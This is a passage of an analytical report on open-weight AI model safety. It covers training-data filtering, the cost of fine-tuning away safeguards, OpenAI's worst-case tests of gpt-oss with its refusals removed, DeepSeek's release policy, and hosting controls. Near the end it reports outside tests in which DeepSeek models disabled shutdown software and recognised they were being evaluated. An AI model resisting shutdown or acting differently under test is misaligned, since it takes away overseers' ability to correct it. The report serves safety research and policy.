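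Casper and colleagues think part of the problem is that researchers train against a narrow range of alterations, so a model may resist those but not others. They also accept that there may be a basic limit to how deeply any method can remove knowledge from a finished model. Among other things, they suggest applying the resistance during pretraining instead, before the knowledge has formed.

### Data filtering and the Deep Ignorance experiment

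If a model never learned a subject, an attacker has to teach it that subject, which should take longer than reviving existing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The models differed in how much text on subjects such as virology and biological weapons the researchers had removed from the training data.

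The filter had two stages. First, a program checked each document against a list of specialist terms that another language model had drawn up from about 24,000 documents on the subjects being filtered out. Roughly 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The rest went to a classifier trained to distinguish worrying documents from ordinary biology and general text. A school lesson on how infections spread and a paper on altering a virus might both contain listed terms, but the classifier should reject only the paper. Because the classifier had so few documents to read, it used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

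The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For most of the data, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, 8.4% of the total. On the last 50 billion tokens, they tried filtering both with and without the classifier, and using it let them keep nearly half of the flagged documents.

The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public test of knowledge that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. They had to clean up the test first, because a model could score 46% on the four-choice questions just by picking the longest answer. On the hardest version, in which the model judges each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no measurable loss in general knowledge outside biology, everyday reasoning or reading comprehension.

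The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which had quickly undone circuit breaking, did not weaken the effect of filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues also added false information about the dangerous subjects to the filtered training data. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models guess answers on the test.

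Filtering gets harder outside an experiment like this one. Large models learn from text in many languages, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not discover that its filter has failed until the end of a long and expensive training run, and may then have to train the model again. The UK AI Security Institute still rates control of the training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with auditing with full access to the model.

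### Putting the knowledge back in the prompt

Filtering removes what a model has memorised, but the model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did badly on these questions without the summaries, but well when the summaries were in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself.

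How much this matters depends on what the user already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage with a search tool can also read it without a model's help, though the model may still save time or explain difficult material. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model ignorant of a field may search it badly, much as non-experts do. Filtering would then still have some value when the model has a search tool, but as far as they know, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

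Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passages, which filtering had not done. The two methods together did better across the tests than either alone, but no combination withstood the hardest test in the paper.

The same weakness can be useful in hosted models. A company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and connect it to a specialist library only for trusted researchers. A publisher of open weights can't restrict access this way because it can't control who supplies the library.

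### Why filtering did little in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the main counterexample. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) mainly covers worst-case tests before release, but according to Casper and colleagues, it also reports that one form of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. The model is much larger than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*, and OpenAI had strong reasons to get the filtering right.

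Casper and colleagues suggest that how well filtering works may depend on the details of how developers do it. This is hard to check because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to remove it. Several large companies mentioned filtering in 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of their method or how they tested it. So although filtering achieved little for gpt-oss, we can't tell whether a stricter filter would have worked.

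Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering lasts when developers remove material on a whole field of science or engineering, but not when they remove material on a niche scientific topic or examples of an attitude, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works better on scientific knowledge than on attitudes because scientific knowledge consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents. A model that never reads those documents can't easily work the facts out, but it can pick up an attitude from all kinds of text. Two other groups found that filtering toxic text can even backfire. Models trained on the cleaner data were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour after safety training, perhaps because a model needs to have seen some of that behaviour to recognise and avoid it.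 When a niche topic is filtered out, the model still learns the surrounding field and can plausibly fill in much of what is missing.

This limits what developers can expect from filtering training data. Fraud and harassment take little specialist knowledge, and a model's refusal to help with them depends on how it was trained to behave rather than on what it knows. To prevent such misuse, a publisher has to rely on refusals that users can easily remove.

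### Finer filters and active suppression

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence on it is dangerous. Rathi and Radford tried removing individual tokens instead. They were partly inspired by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some French from scattered phrases in English web pages. A document filter could have removed those phrases only by discarding the English text around them.

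One study of training-data filtering tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, a neighbouring subject, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. With medical tokens removed, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exam questions and did slightly worse in biology, but lost nothing in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

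A filtered model may still answer questions about the missing subject. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. Such answers could mislead honest users, so developers may want to add refusal training. Earlier work on toxic text suggested that this might fail because a filtered model wouldn't recognise the subject. But Rathi and Radford found that the model trained with medical tokens removed learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering did much worse, refusing ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

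In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested building in resistance during pretraining. They filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, trained the model for one step to get worse at predicting some of the removed text. The table shows how many tokens of medical articles each protected model had to be trained on to match an unfiltered model of the same size, and how much the method harmed the larger model's performance in biology before any tampering.

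| Method | Tokens to catch up, 113 million parameters | Tokens to catch up, 1.03 billion parameters | Added error on biology questions, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 | 0.44 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 | 1.13 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 | 0.59 |

Suppression tripled the small model's resistance and increased the large model's about twentyfold, while harming performance in biology only slightly more than filtering alone. RMU did twice as much harm as suppression and provided a fraction of the resistance. If the gain keeps growing with model size, suppression would be most useful for the large models that cause most concern, but nobody has shown that this trend continues beyond a billion parameters.

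Two million tokens is still only about fifteen novels' worth of text, and far below the 300 million that the models in Deep Ignorance withstood, although those models were protected only by filtering. The two experiments also measured resistance differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model could predict medical articles as well as a small unfiltered model could, while Deep Ignorance tested whether its models could answer specialist questions. In longer runs, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models still scored lower than the document-filtered ones on medical questions but ended up level with the token-filtered ones. A method's resistance therefore depends on how it is measured, and a developer that quotes a figure should also say what it measured.

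Some researchers are trying to avoid having to choose between a knowledgeable model and a safe one by confining the unwanted knowledge to a small part of the weights during training. The developer can then remove that part before release. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, point out that this can produce two models, one with the knowledge for trusted users and one without it. A developer could publish the weights of the model without the knowledge and keep the other on its own servers.

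### What it costs to undo a filter

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in Deep Ignorance would cost less than $100 in computing time.

That estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the text may be the main obstacle, since WMDP reports spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which cover only harmless stand-ins. Dangerous material could be harder to collect and would take more expertise to judge. But nobody knows how good a collection has to be, and a smaller or messier one might still give an attacker most of what they want.

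Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, 2026) tested the original Deep Ignorance models and dispute that the missing knowledge explains the tamper resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured.

Only one person has to restore the missing knowledge, however much work that takes, because they can then share the resulting model, just as people share models with the refusals removed. Tamper resistance doesn't stop the copies, but it reduces the number of people who can make the first one. Filtering probably does this better than refusal training, because undoing it requires specialist material as well as computing time, and the people who have that material may be few or unwilling to share it.

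### Biological models trained without viruses

Some of the clearest examples of filtering come from models trained on biological sequences. Scientists use them to predict how a protein folds or what a mutation does, and developers typically publish the weights. Maiwald and colleagues describe two models whose developers left out viral data for safety. Evo 2 was trained on genomes, but not those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open was trained on proteins, but its developers excluded a large set of viral ones. This made it substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and changed little else.

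Maiwald and colleagues report that Black and colleagues later fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes of a kind absent from its training data and improved some of the abilities its developers had wanted to limit. But no version of Evo 2 trained on the full data exists for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the lost ability came back.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with and without viral proteins. They used the design of ESM-2, an older protein model, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Leaving out the viruses made the models worse on viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins, and the gap on viral proteins widened with model size. In the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by 0.124 for viral proteins. Most of that drop came from one family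 of viruses, and some other families showed almost no change.

A narrow filter achieved much of the effect of a broad one. In the second-largest model, removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans (about 0.1% of the data) worsened predictions on viral proteins nearly two-thirds as much as removing those of all viruses and their close relatives (4.8%).

Further training on the omitted families brought the models almost entirely back to the level of the unfiltered ones, and cost less than $80 even in the most expensive case. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. But the argument that data is the bottleneck is weaker here than for language models, because most of the relevant protein sequences are already public.

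More encouragingly, the models became good at predicting a virus family's proteins only with data from that family. Controlling access to the most sensitive sequences might therefore limit what people can do with a published model. Such controls would work better for new data than for sequences already in circulation, and someone other than the model's developer would usually have to impose them. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself and may need support from controls on data or on the models. They also stress that their tests measure predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, which involves physical steps that no model can perform by itself.

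### Why cyber skills are hard to filter

The UK AI Security Institute lists attacks on computer systems, along with biological threats, among the subjects that developers could filter out. But Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit an ability that is closely tied to a useful one, as attack is to defence in cybersecurity.

Most users of a language model would never miss detailed knowledge of how to alter a biological virus, but programmers need knowledge of software flaws to write safe code. To fix a flaw, they have to recognise it and understand what an intruder could do with it. Attackers can learn where to look from the same security notices that administrators use to learn what to repair. A model trained without such material would probably be worse at attacking systems, but it would also write insecure programs and overlook flaws in other people's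 code.

Developers could remove a narrower set of documents, such as collections of working attack code, which might make a model less convenient for unskilled criminals. But a model that is good at programming and understands networks may be able to work out much of what is missing. Casper and colleagues say that researchers can't yet predict when models will develop dangerous abilities from harmless data. The only sure way to keep a model from learning to write attacks would be to make it bad at programming, and few developers would accept that because they compete on software engineering tests such as DeepSWE.

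Keeping knowledge of attacks out of a model would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face's investigators turned to open-weight models in July 2026, and those models would have been little use if they had never learned how attacks work.

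## Testing a model without its safeguards before deciding to publish it

Anyone who downloads a model can remove most of the safeguards in its weights, so a developer learns little about the risks of releasing it by testing it with those safeguards intact. The developer can instead remove them from a private copy and measure what that copy can do before deciding whether to publish. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. Other developers had estimated the possible harm from open-weight models by reporting how often the official version refused unsafe requests.

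Refusals can make a model seem to know less than it does. In one OpenAI test, the official gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. An altered copy scored higher than the researchers' baseline for human experts.

### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

The study covered biology and cybersecurity. It left out models' ability to improve themselves, which OpenAI also tracks, because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and more fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. To find out what this attacker could achieve, they trained private copies of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing and to do better at biology or hacking tasks. The copies refused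 almost no unsafe requests, and removing the refusals did little or no harm to general ability.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether attackers could bring the model up to "High" capability, a threshold in OpenAI's rules on severe risks, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. A model reaches High in biology when it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

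For the first question, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. In biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the hosted model. For the second question, they used three open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped run four further tests.

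| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Solving problems in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
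| Four tests with SecureBio, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. The hacking puzzles were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a program or decodes a file to find a hidden piece of text. The original model never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. Repeated attempts might help an attacker more than the extra training. The researchers estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own machine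 could perhaps make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to what open models could do in biology. They say their findings were one factor in OpenAI's decision to publish the weights in August 2025.

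The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers fine-tuned only their own model. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 might also have scored higher after similar fine-tuning. The finding that gpt-oss stayed below High could understate its capabilities, because the researchers had fairly little training data, gave the model simple tools, and didn't restore the biological text OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack. A worst-case estimate is the worst result the testers managed to produce, so a small developer without OpenAI's equipment might produce a much milder one.

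As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek used to publish very little about safety testing. By September 2025 it had tested its models internally for severe risks, according to South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says*, but Chinese companies didn't announce such results. That December it released V3.2 with a system card that mentioned no pre-release safety tests, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out.

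On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The company assesses open release separately from its website and API. The news article *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that every model DeepSeek plans to publish must be tested in all four areas without the filters used on its service.

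If DeepSeek removes only the filters, its test is weaker than OpenAI's. The model would still have its trained refusals, and a low score could mean it declined to answer, as the official gpt-oss did. To learn what an attacker could do with the weights, DeepSeek would have to remove the refusals too.

DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in the release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). DeepSeek then compares the model with a reference set of open-weight models and another of the most advanced models available anywhere. TechNode notes that DeepSeek sets a separate level for each kind of risk rather than using an overall ranking.

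A model is at L1 for a given risk if it is weaker than the strongest open-weight reference model. DeepSeek can publish the weights after the ordinary safety assessment. At L2, the model matches or beats that reference but falls short of the most advanced models. DeepSeek must then analyse how close the model comes to the company's red lines (the limits of acceptable risk). It must also apply its protections strictly, favour those that still work after release, and consider publishing in stages.

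An L3 model matches or beats the most advanced models. DeepSeek can't publish its weights unless the analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and staff have to document that margin internally. DeepSeek's AI ethics committee must also approve the publication of any model at L2 or above. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams such as safety, legal and product, and can invite outside experts.

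Accounts of the policy differ on which models must be tested without filters. 程 and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* list the tests as a condition for L2, while 刘 and TechNode describe them as required for every open-weight candidate. The difference matters for L1 models, which otherwise face few checks.

The table shows how the policy would apply to three imaginary models, with invented scores. The strongest open-weight reference scores 60 for cyberattacks and 50 for chemical and biological threats, and the most advanced hosted model scores 80 and 70. All three imaginary models are at L1 for manipulation and loss of control.

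| Model | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological threats | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 (L1) | 45 (L1) | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| B | 65 (L2) | 45 (L1) | Analyse the red lines for cyberattacks, test without filters, consider stages and get the committee's approval |
| C | 65 (L2) | 72 (L3) | Do everything required for B, and document a safety margin for chemical and biological threats |

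Model B would be harmless in biology by this measure, but DeepSeek can't publish only the biological part of a model, so one area at L2 is enough to hold up the whole release. If DeepSeek couldn't document a margin for Model C, it could still offer C through its own service, provided the separate assessment found the risk acceptable with filters and account checks in place.

An outside measurement can help narrow down a real model's level. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the most advanced models. That would suggest L1 or L2, depending on which other open models are available. But CAISI's estimate combines several subjects, and a model can lag overall while doing well in one of them.

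In 刘's account of DeepSeek's policy, risk depends on how a model tends to behave, what resources it can use and where people deploy it, as well as on its capabilities. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety isn't a property of the model alone. This view is hard to apply to an open release because DeepSeek can't know where people will deploy the model. The cautious approach is to assume that some users will give it powerful tools, leave it unsupervised and train away any safe behavior it has.

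### What outside testers found in DeepSeek's models

On 25 November 2026, eight days before the policy came out, Concordia AI published an assessment of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, the August version of V4 Pro. Concordia also helped Z.ai write its risk framework. DeepSeek paid for the work and agreed not to change or block the findings, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. Concordia found that the model had a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers, but that it sometimes resisted attempts to shut it down.

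The August version of DeepSeek's model was much safer than the April version. But Concordia's researchers warned that the improvement relied on safeguards that skilled attackers could bypass (dnoticias.pt, *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação*, 2026). The improvement should therefore benefit people who use the model as DeepSeek supplied it, but we can infer less from it about what a skilled attacker could do with the weights. The assessment appeared more than three months after the August version, too late to affect the decision to release it.

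Another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, tested a newer model, V4.1 Flash, without money or special access from DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was about to happen. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. This large drop from a single instruction supports DeepSeek's point about the deployment environment, but DeepSeek can't make people who run their own copy include that instruction.

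Fangcun also found that the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test, so it may behave differently in normal use. Researchers at Fudan University found the same ability in several leading Chinese and Western models, dnoticias.pt reports. This is a serious problem for tests of how a model tends to behave, but it probably matters less for tests like OpenAI's, in which researchers train the model to perform as well as it can.

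### Meta and Mistral

Other developers have had much looser rules. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard for deciding when to publish a model's weights. Meta had a written safety framework but had published the weights of its most advanced models without a public assessment against that framework. The framework didn't commit Meta to disclosing such an assessment, so outsiders couldn't check whether the company had followed its own rules.

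Mistral had published only a framework for moderating what users type into its models, with no further tests of what the models could do. These findings date from July 2025. Both companies have since released newer open-weight models, so their rules may have changed.

On paper, DeepSeek now promises more than either company did then. It has committed to accompanying each release with a model card that summarises the test results, including any from outside testers, and gives the reasons for releasing the model. Outsiders could at least compare those reasons with the results.

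### How small steps add up

If developers compare each new model only with the best existing open one, risk can build up over successive releases, as Tse and colleagues warn. Suppose, on the invented scale for cyberattacks, that serious danger starts at 90 and each record-breaking open model beats the last by five points. Six releases would take the record from 60 to 90. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend that developers also consider the absolute risk. OpenAI did so in its first question, which was whether gpt-oss could reach a set threshold, whatever other open models could do.

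DeepSeek's policy partly addresses the problem. Any model that sets a new open record is rated L2 or higher, so it needs a red-line analysis. 程 adds that DeepSeek's risk estimates must record both a model's marginal and cumulative contributions. If DeepSeek applied this strictly, it would refuse to publish the sixth model in the example, however small the last step was.

The policy works less well when another company sets the record. If a rival published an open model that scored 92, a DeepSeek model that scored 91 would be at L1, and DeepSeek could publish it without a red-line analysis even though it was past the point of serious danger. The same thing happens at lower scores, where Model B starts at L2 with a score of 65 but drops to L1 once a rival publishes an open model that scores 70.

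Under the marginal-risk argument, this may be acceptable if the rival's model is just as useful to attackers. The scores alone can't show that because, as Wallace and colleagues mention, models can also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run, and in how often they make things up.

A developer could stop its reference from drifting by fixing it to the best open model on a particular date. It would then also withhold models that added nothing to what was already available, while less cautious developers kept publishing. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish, with hardly any testing, a model that another considers too dangerous to release. A fixed reference would therefore be much more useful if competing developers shared it.

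### What tests before release can't cover

Even a thorough test shows only what people can do with the model at the time. They can later make it more capable by using it with new tools and software, even without changing it, or by altering it in new ways. Casper and colleagues note that research on tamper resistance has concentrated on fine-tuning, although people can also merge a model with another or remove parts of it. Nobody yet knows which kinds of alteration a developer can safely leave untested.

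A developer can repeat its tests when a new method appears, but it can't change the copies people already have. DeepSeek says it will monitor research and public reports about its released models. This monitoring could help it decide whether to publish its next model more than it reduces the risk from those already released.

A safety margin is a sensible response because it leaves room for improvements that nobody has measured. It is hard to say how large the margin should be, and 程 considers this an open question for the whole industry. If testers expected later improvements to add ten points to a model's score, they would want it to score at least ten points below the red line, but they have no reliable way to predict the gain.

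For now, DeepSeek decides for itself whether the margin is large enough. Its committee consists of people from its own teams and any invited experts, and the company documents the margin internally. The models that need a margin are its strongest, which are also likely to bring it the most attention and customers. 刘 writes that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep self-imposed safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests.

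### Releasing in stages and letting outsiders test

A developer can rely less on its own forecasts by widening access in steps while keeping the weights private. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, starting with vetted security partners. Casper and colleagues suggest a hosted fine-tuning service as another step. The developer would put few restrictions on what customers train the model to do, to see what people would do with the weights. Customers who face no restrictions also have little reason to disguise what they are doing.

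A developer may also be able to release a model without giving up full control of it. One way is to give users most of the model and keep the rest on the developer's own server. But attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, especially if it is small, and constantly exchanging data with the server slows the model down. A developer could also encrypt the whole model and keep the only means of preparing requests for it, but current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and leading language models have billions.

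Staged release can miss a patient attacker, who can behave well during the trial or wait for the weights. It is better at revealing accidents, unexpected uses and flaws that honest testers report. The delay also gives defenders some time to prepare. Publishing the weights is still irreversible, so the trial helps only if the developer is willing to cancel or change the release in response to the findings.

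Outside testers can correct for a developer's optimism, but only if they have enough access and report to the developer early enough. Ideally, they would get the weights before release, alter them as an attacker might, and publish what they found. DeepSeek promised not to interfere with Concordia's findings, but Concordia reported them after the release. Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek and had no special access. It tested the model through DeepSeek's public API, so its tests covered the hosted model but not the versions someone could make by altering the weights.

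Other Chinese developers have brought in outside assessors. Metro Libre reports that Tencent examined its Hy4 model with Fangcun and Alice, an Israeli-American company, and that Z.ai worked with Concordia in September. Concordia and Fangcun may want further work from the companies they assess, which could make them reluctant to publish a damaging result. Unless the law requires testing, a developer can also choose a more lenient tester next time, or release a model against the testers' advice.

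## Platforms, hosts, hardware and payments between the weights and their users

A published model usually reaches its users through other companies. Someone has to store the file, and someone has to own computers that can run it. Many people use the model through an app built by a third company, and they get the app from an app store and pay by card. Any of these companies can refuse a customer, and some can see what the customer does with the model.

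Tse and colleagues say that an earlier framework for managing AI risks relied on identity checks, limits on what users could send and receive through the API, and oversight of where customers deployed the model. A developer loses all three when it publishes the weights. But a company that hosts the model for its own customers can choose to run the same checks through its own interface.

### From the download page to the payment

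The table follows the weights from the download page to a paying user.

| Step | Who can refuse, monitor or remove | What a determined user does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Download platform | Sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai can reject or delete a model, or ask people to register first | Finds a copy on another site or gets one from a friend |
| Modified version | The same sites can delete it and ban the uploader | Makes the changes at home, or swaps files in a private group |
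| Hosting company | The host can check identities, filter and log requests, and close accounts | Switches to a less strict host, or rents machines and runs the model alone |
| Hardware | Cloud companies can check who rents their machines, and governments can restrict chip exports | Rents elsewhere or chooses a smaller model |
| Application | The app's maker can limit what users ask for | Uses free software that runs the model directly |
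| App store | Apple and Google can remove the app | Uses the website or the weights |
| Payment | Card companies and processors can drop a business | Pays another way, or runs a free copy |

Few people go through all seven steps. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers needs only the download and the hardware. App stores and payment companies have the least influence over the weights themselves, because someone who runs a free copy at home needs neither.

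Platforms can still be the right place to act. South Korea's government temporarily had DeepSeek's chatbot pulled from the country's app stores over allegations that the company sent user data to China without consent, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. DeepSeek's weights stayed on the internet, but removing the app was a sensible response because people who run the weights on their own machines don't send DeepSeek any data.

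Download platforms have more influence, since most people look for models on one or two sites. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia is expected to buy Hugging Face, the best-known of these sites, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia, which profits from wider use of open-weight models, would then decide which ones Hugging Face removes.

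A platform could also verify users before letting them download weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users. This might slow a model's spread, but the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

### Kimi K3 needs servers, an image model needs a home computer

To run at a reasonable speed, a model has to fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run it. The weights take up roughly this much:

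Memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. They can also round them to eight or four bits, which is called quantisation. This makes the model smaller but may reduce its accuracy.

*Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's official description of the model, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters and says that the company trained it to work with four-bit weights. At half a byte each, the weights should take up 1,400 gigabytes (GB). The chipmaker AMD (2026) measured the file at about 1,560 GB, which is larger because some parts of the model stay at 16 bits and the four-bit format stores additional scaling numbers.

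| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Estimated memory for weights | What can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (images) | About 1 billion | 2 | 2 GB | A home computer |
| Small distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 8 billion | 2 | 16 GB | A good personal computer |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 1 | 405 GB | Eight Nvidia H100 GPUs |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 0.5 | 1,400 GB | Eight AMD MI355X GPUs, or 32 H100s |

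A model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and Solaiman and colleagues suggest adding around 20% for this.

Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, picking 16 of its 896 smaller networks, called experts. This saves a lot of calculation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be ready. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) calls limited GPU memory a key barrier for organisations that want to run such models themselves. The paper develops a form of offloading, which means keeping some experts outside the GPU's memory and fetching them when needed. Offloading makes cheaper machines usable, but the fetching takes time.

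Someone who can't afford the hardware can rent it. In July 2026 Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s at $64 an hour. The model was ready to answer requests eleven minutes after the software started. Renting those H100s for a day costs about $1,500, while buying them would cost about $800,000, not counting servers, at the early-2025 price that Solaiman and colleagues use. Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for serving the model efficiently, so a smaller setup is probably a poor way to serve many customers.

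For most individuals, $1,500 a day is too much to spend on running Kimi K3 when a host will answer the same question for a few cents, but an organised criminal group could afford it. A company that rents out bare machines knows who pays but usually doesn't see the prompts, so the group would avoid a host's filters and face only an account check. The group could also sell access to others without checking them. The hardware requirement therefore does more to limit how many people run the model than how many can use an unfiltered copy.

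That limit doesn't apply to small image models. Anyone with a fairly good home computer can run one without relying on any online service other than the site they got the model from.

### How much use goes through a host

Hosts' checks affect only hosted use, and the public figures can't show how much of all open-weight use is hosted. They come from gateways, services that pass customers' requests on to many different models, and a gateway has no record of models that people run on their own machines.

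*State of AI* (2026) analyses the largest of these datasets, 100 trillion tokens of traffic on the gateway OpenRouter. In a more recent snapshot of OpenRouter, the investor Tomasz Tunguz found that open-weight models produced 69.1% of the tokens he could classify. On a gateway run by the software company Vercel, their share was 29% in June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. The two gateways have different customers, and neither figure describes the whole market.

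*The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an essay on Mozilla.ai's blog, argues that OpenRouter's data misses small models in particular. Developers design models with fewer than 15 billion parameters to run on ordinary computers, and the essay says it is highly probable that many people use them that way. Most use of the largest models probably goes through hosts because the hardware is expensive, but we don't know how much use of the smallest models does.

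Hosts' terms generally forbid illegal use, but enforcing them means checking what customers do. Some hosts promise not to keep prompts, which business customers like but which prevents the host from looking for patterns in past requests.

Open-weight models bring in little money per token, which may discourage hosts from spending much on monitoring. On Vercel's gateway, they accounted for 29% of tokens but less than 4% of spending, while Anthropic's models accounted for 32% of tokens and 61% of spending. Customers paid roughly 14 times as much per token for Anthropic's models. Hosts can run automated filters cheaply, but employing people to investigate suspicious accounts is expensive.

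Customers can also switch hosts easily. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared companies that host the same open-weight models. The leading hosts offered similar numbers of models, and most prices for popular models were within 5% of the developer's own. Speed varied much more. A customer banned by one host can probably get the same model from another at about the same price. One strict host can keep misuse off its own service, but reducing misuse overall would require similar checks at most other hosts.

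### LAMEHUG, a piece of malware that depended on a host

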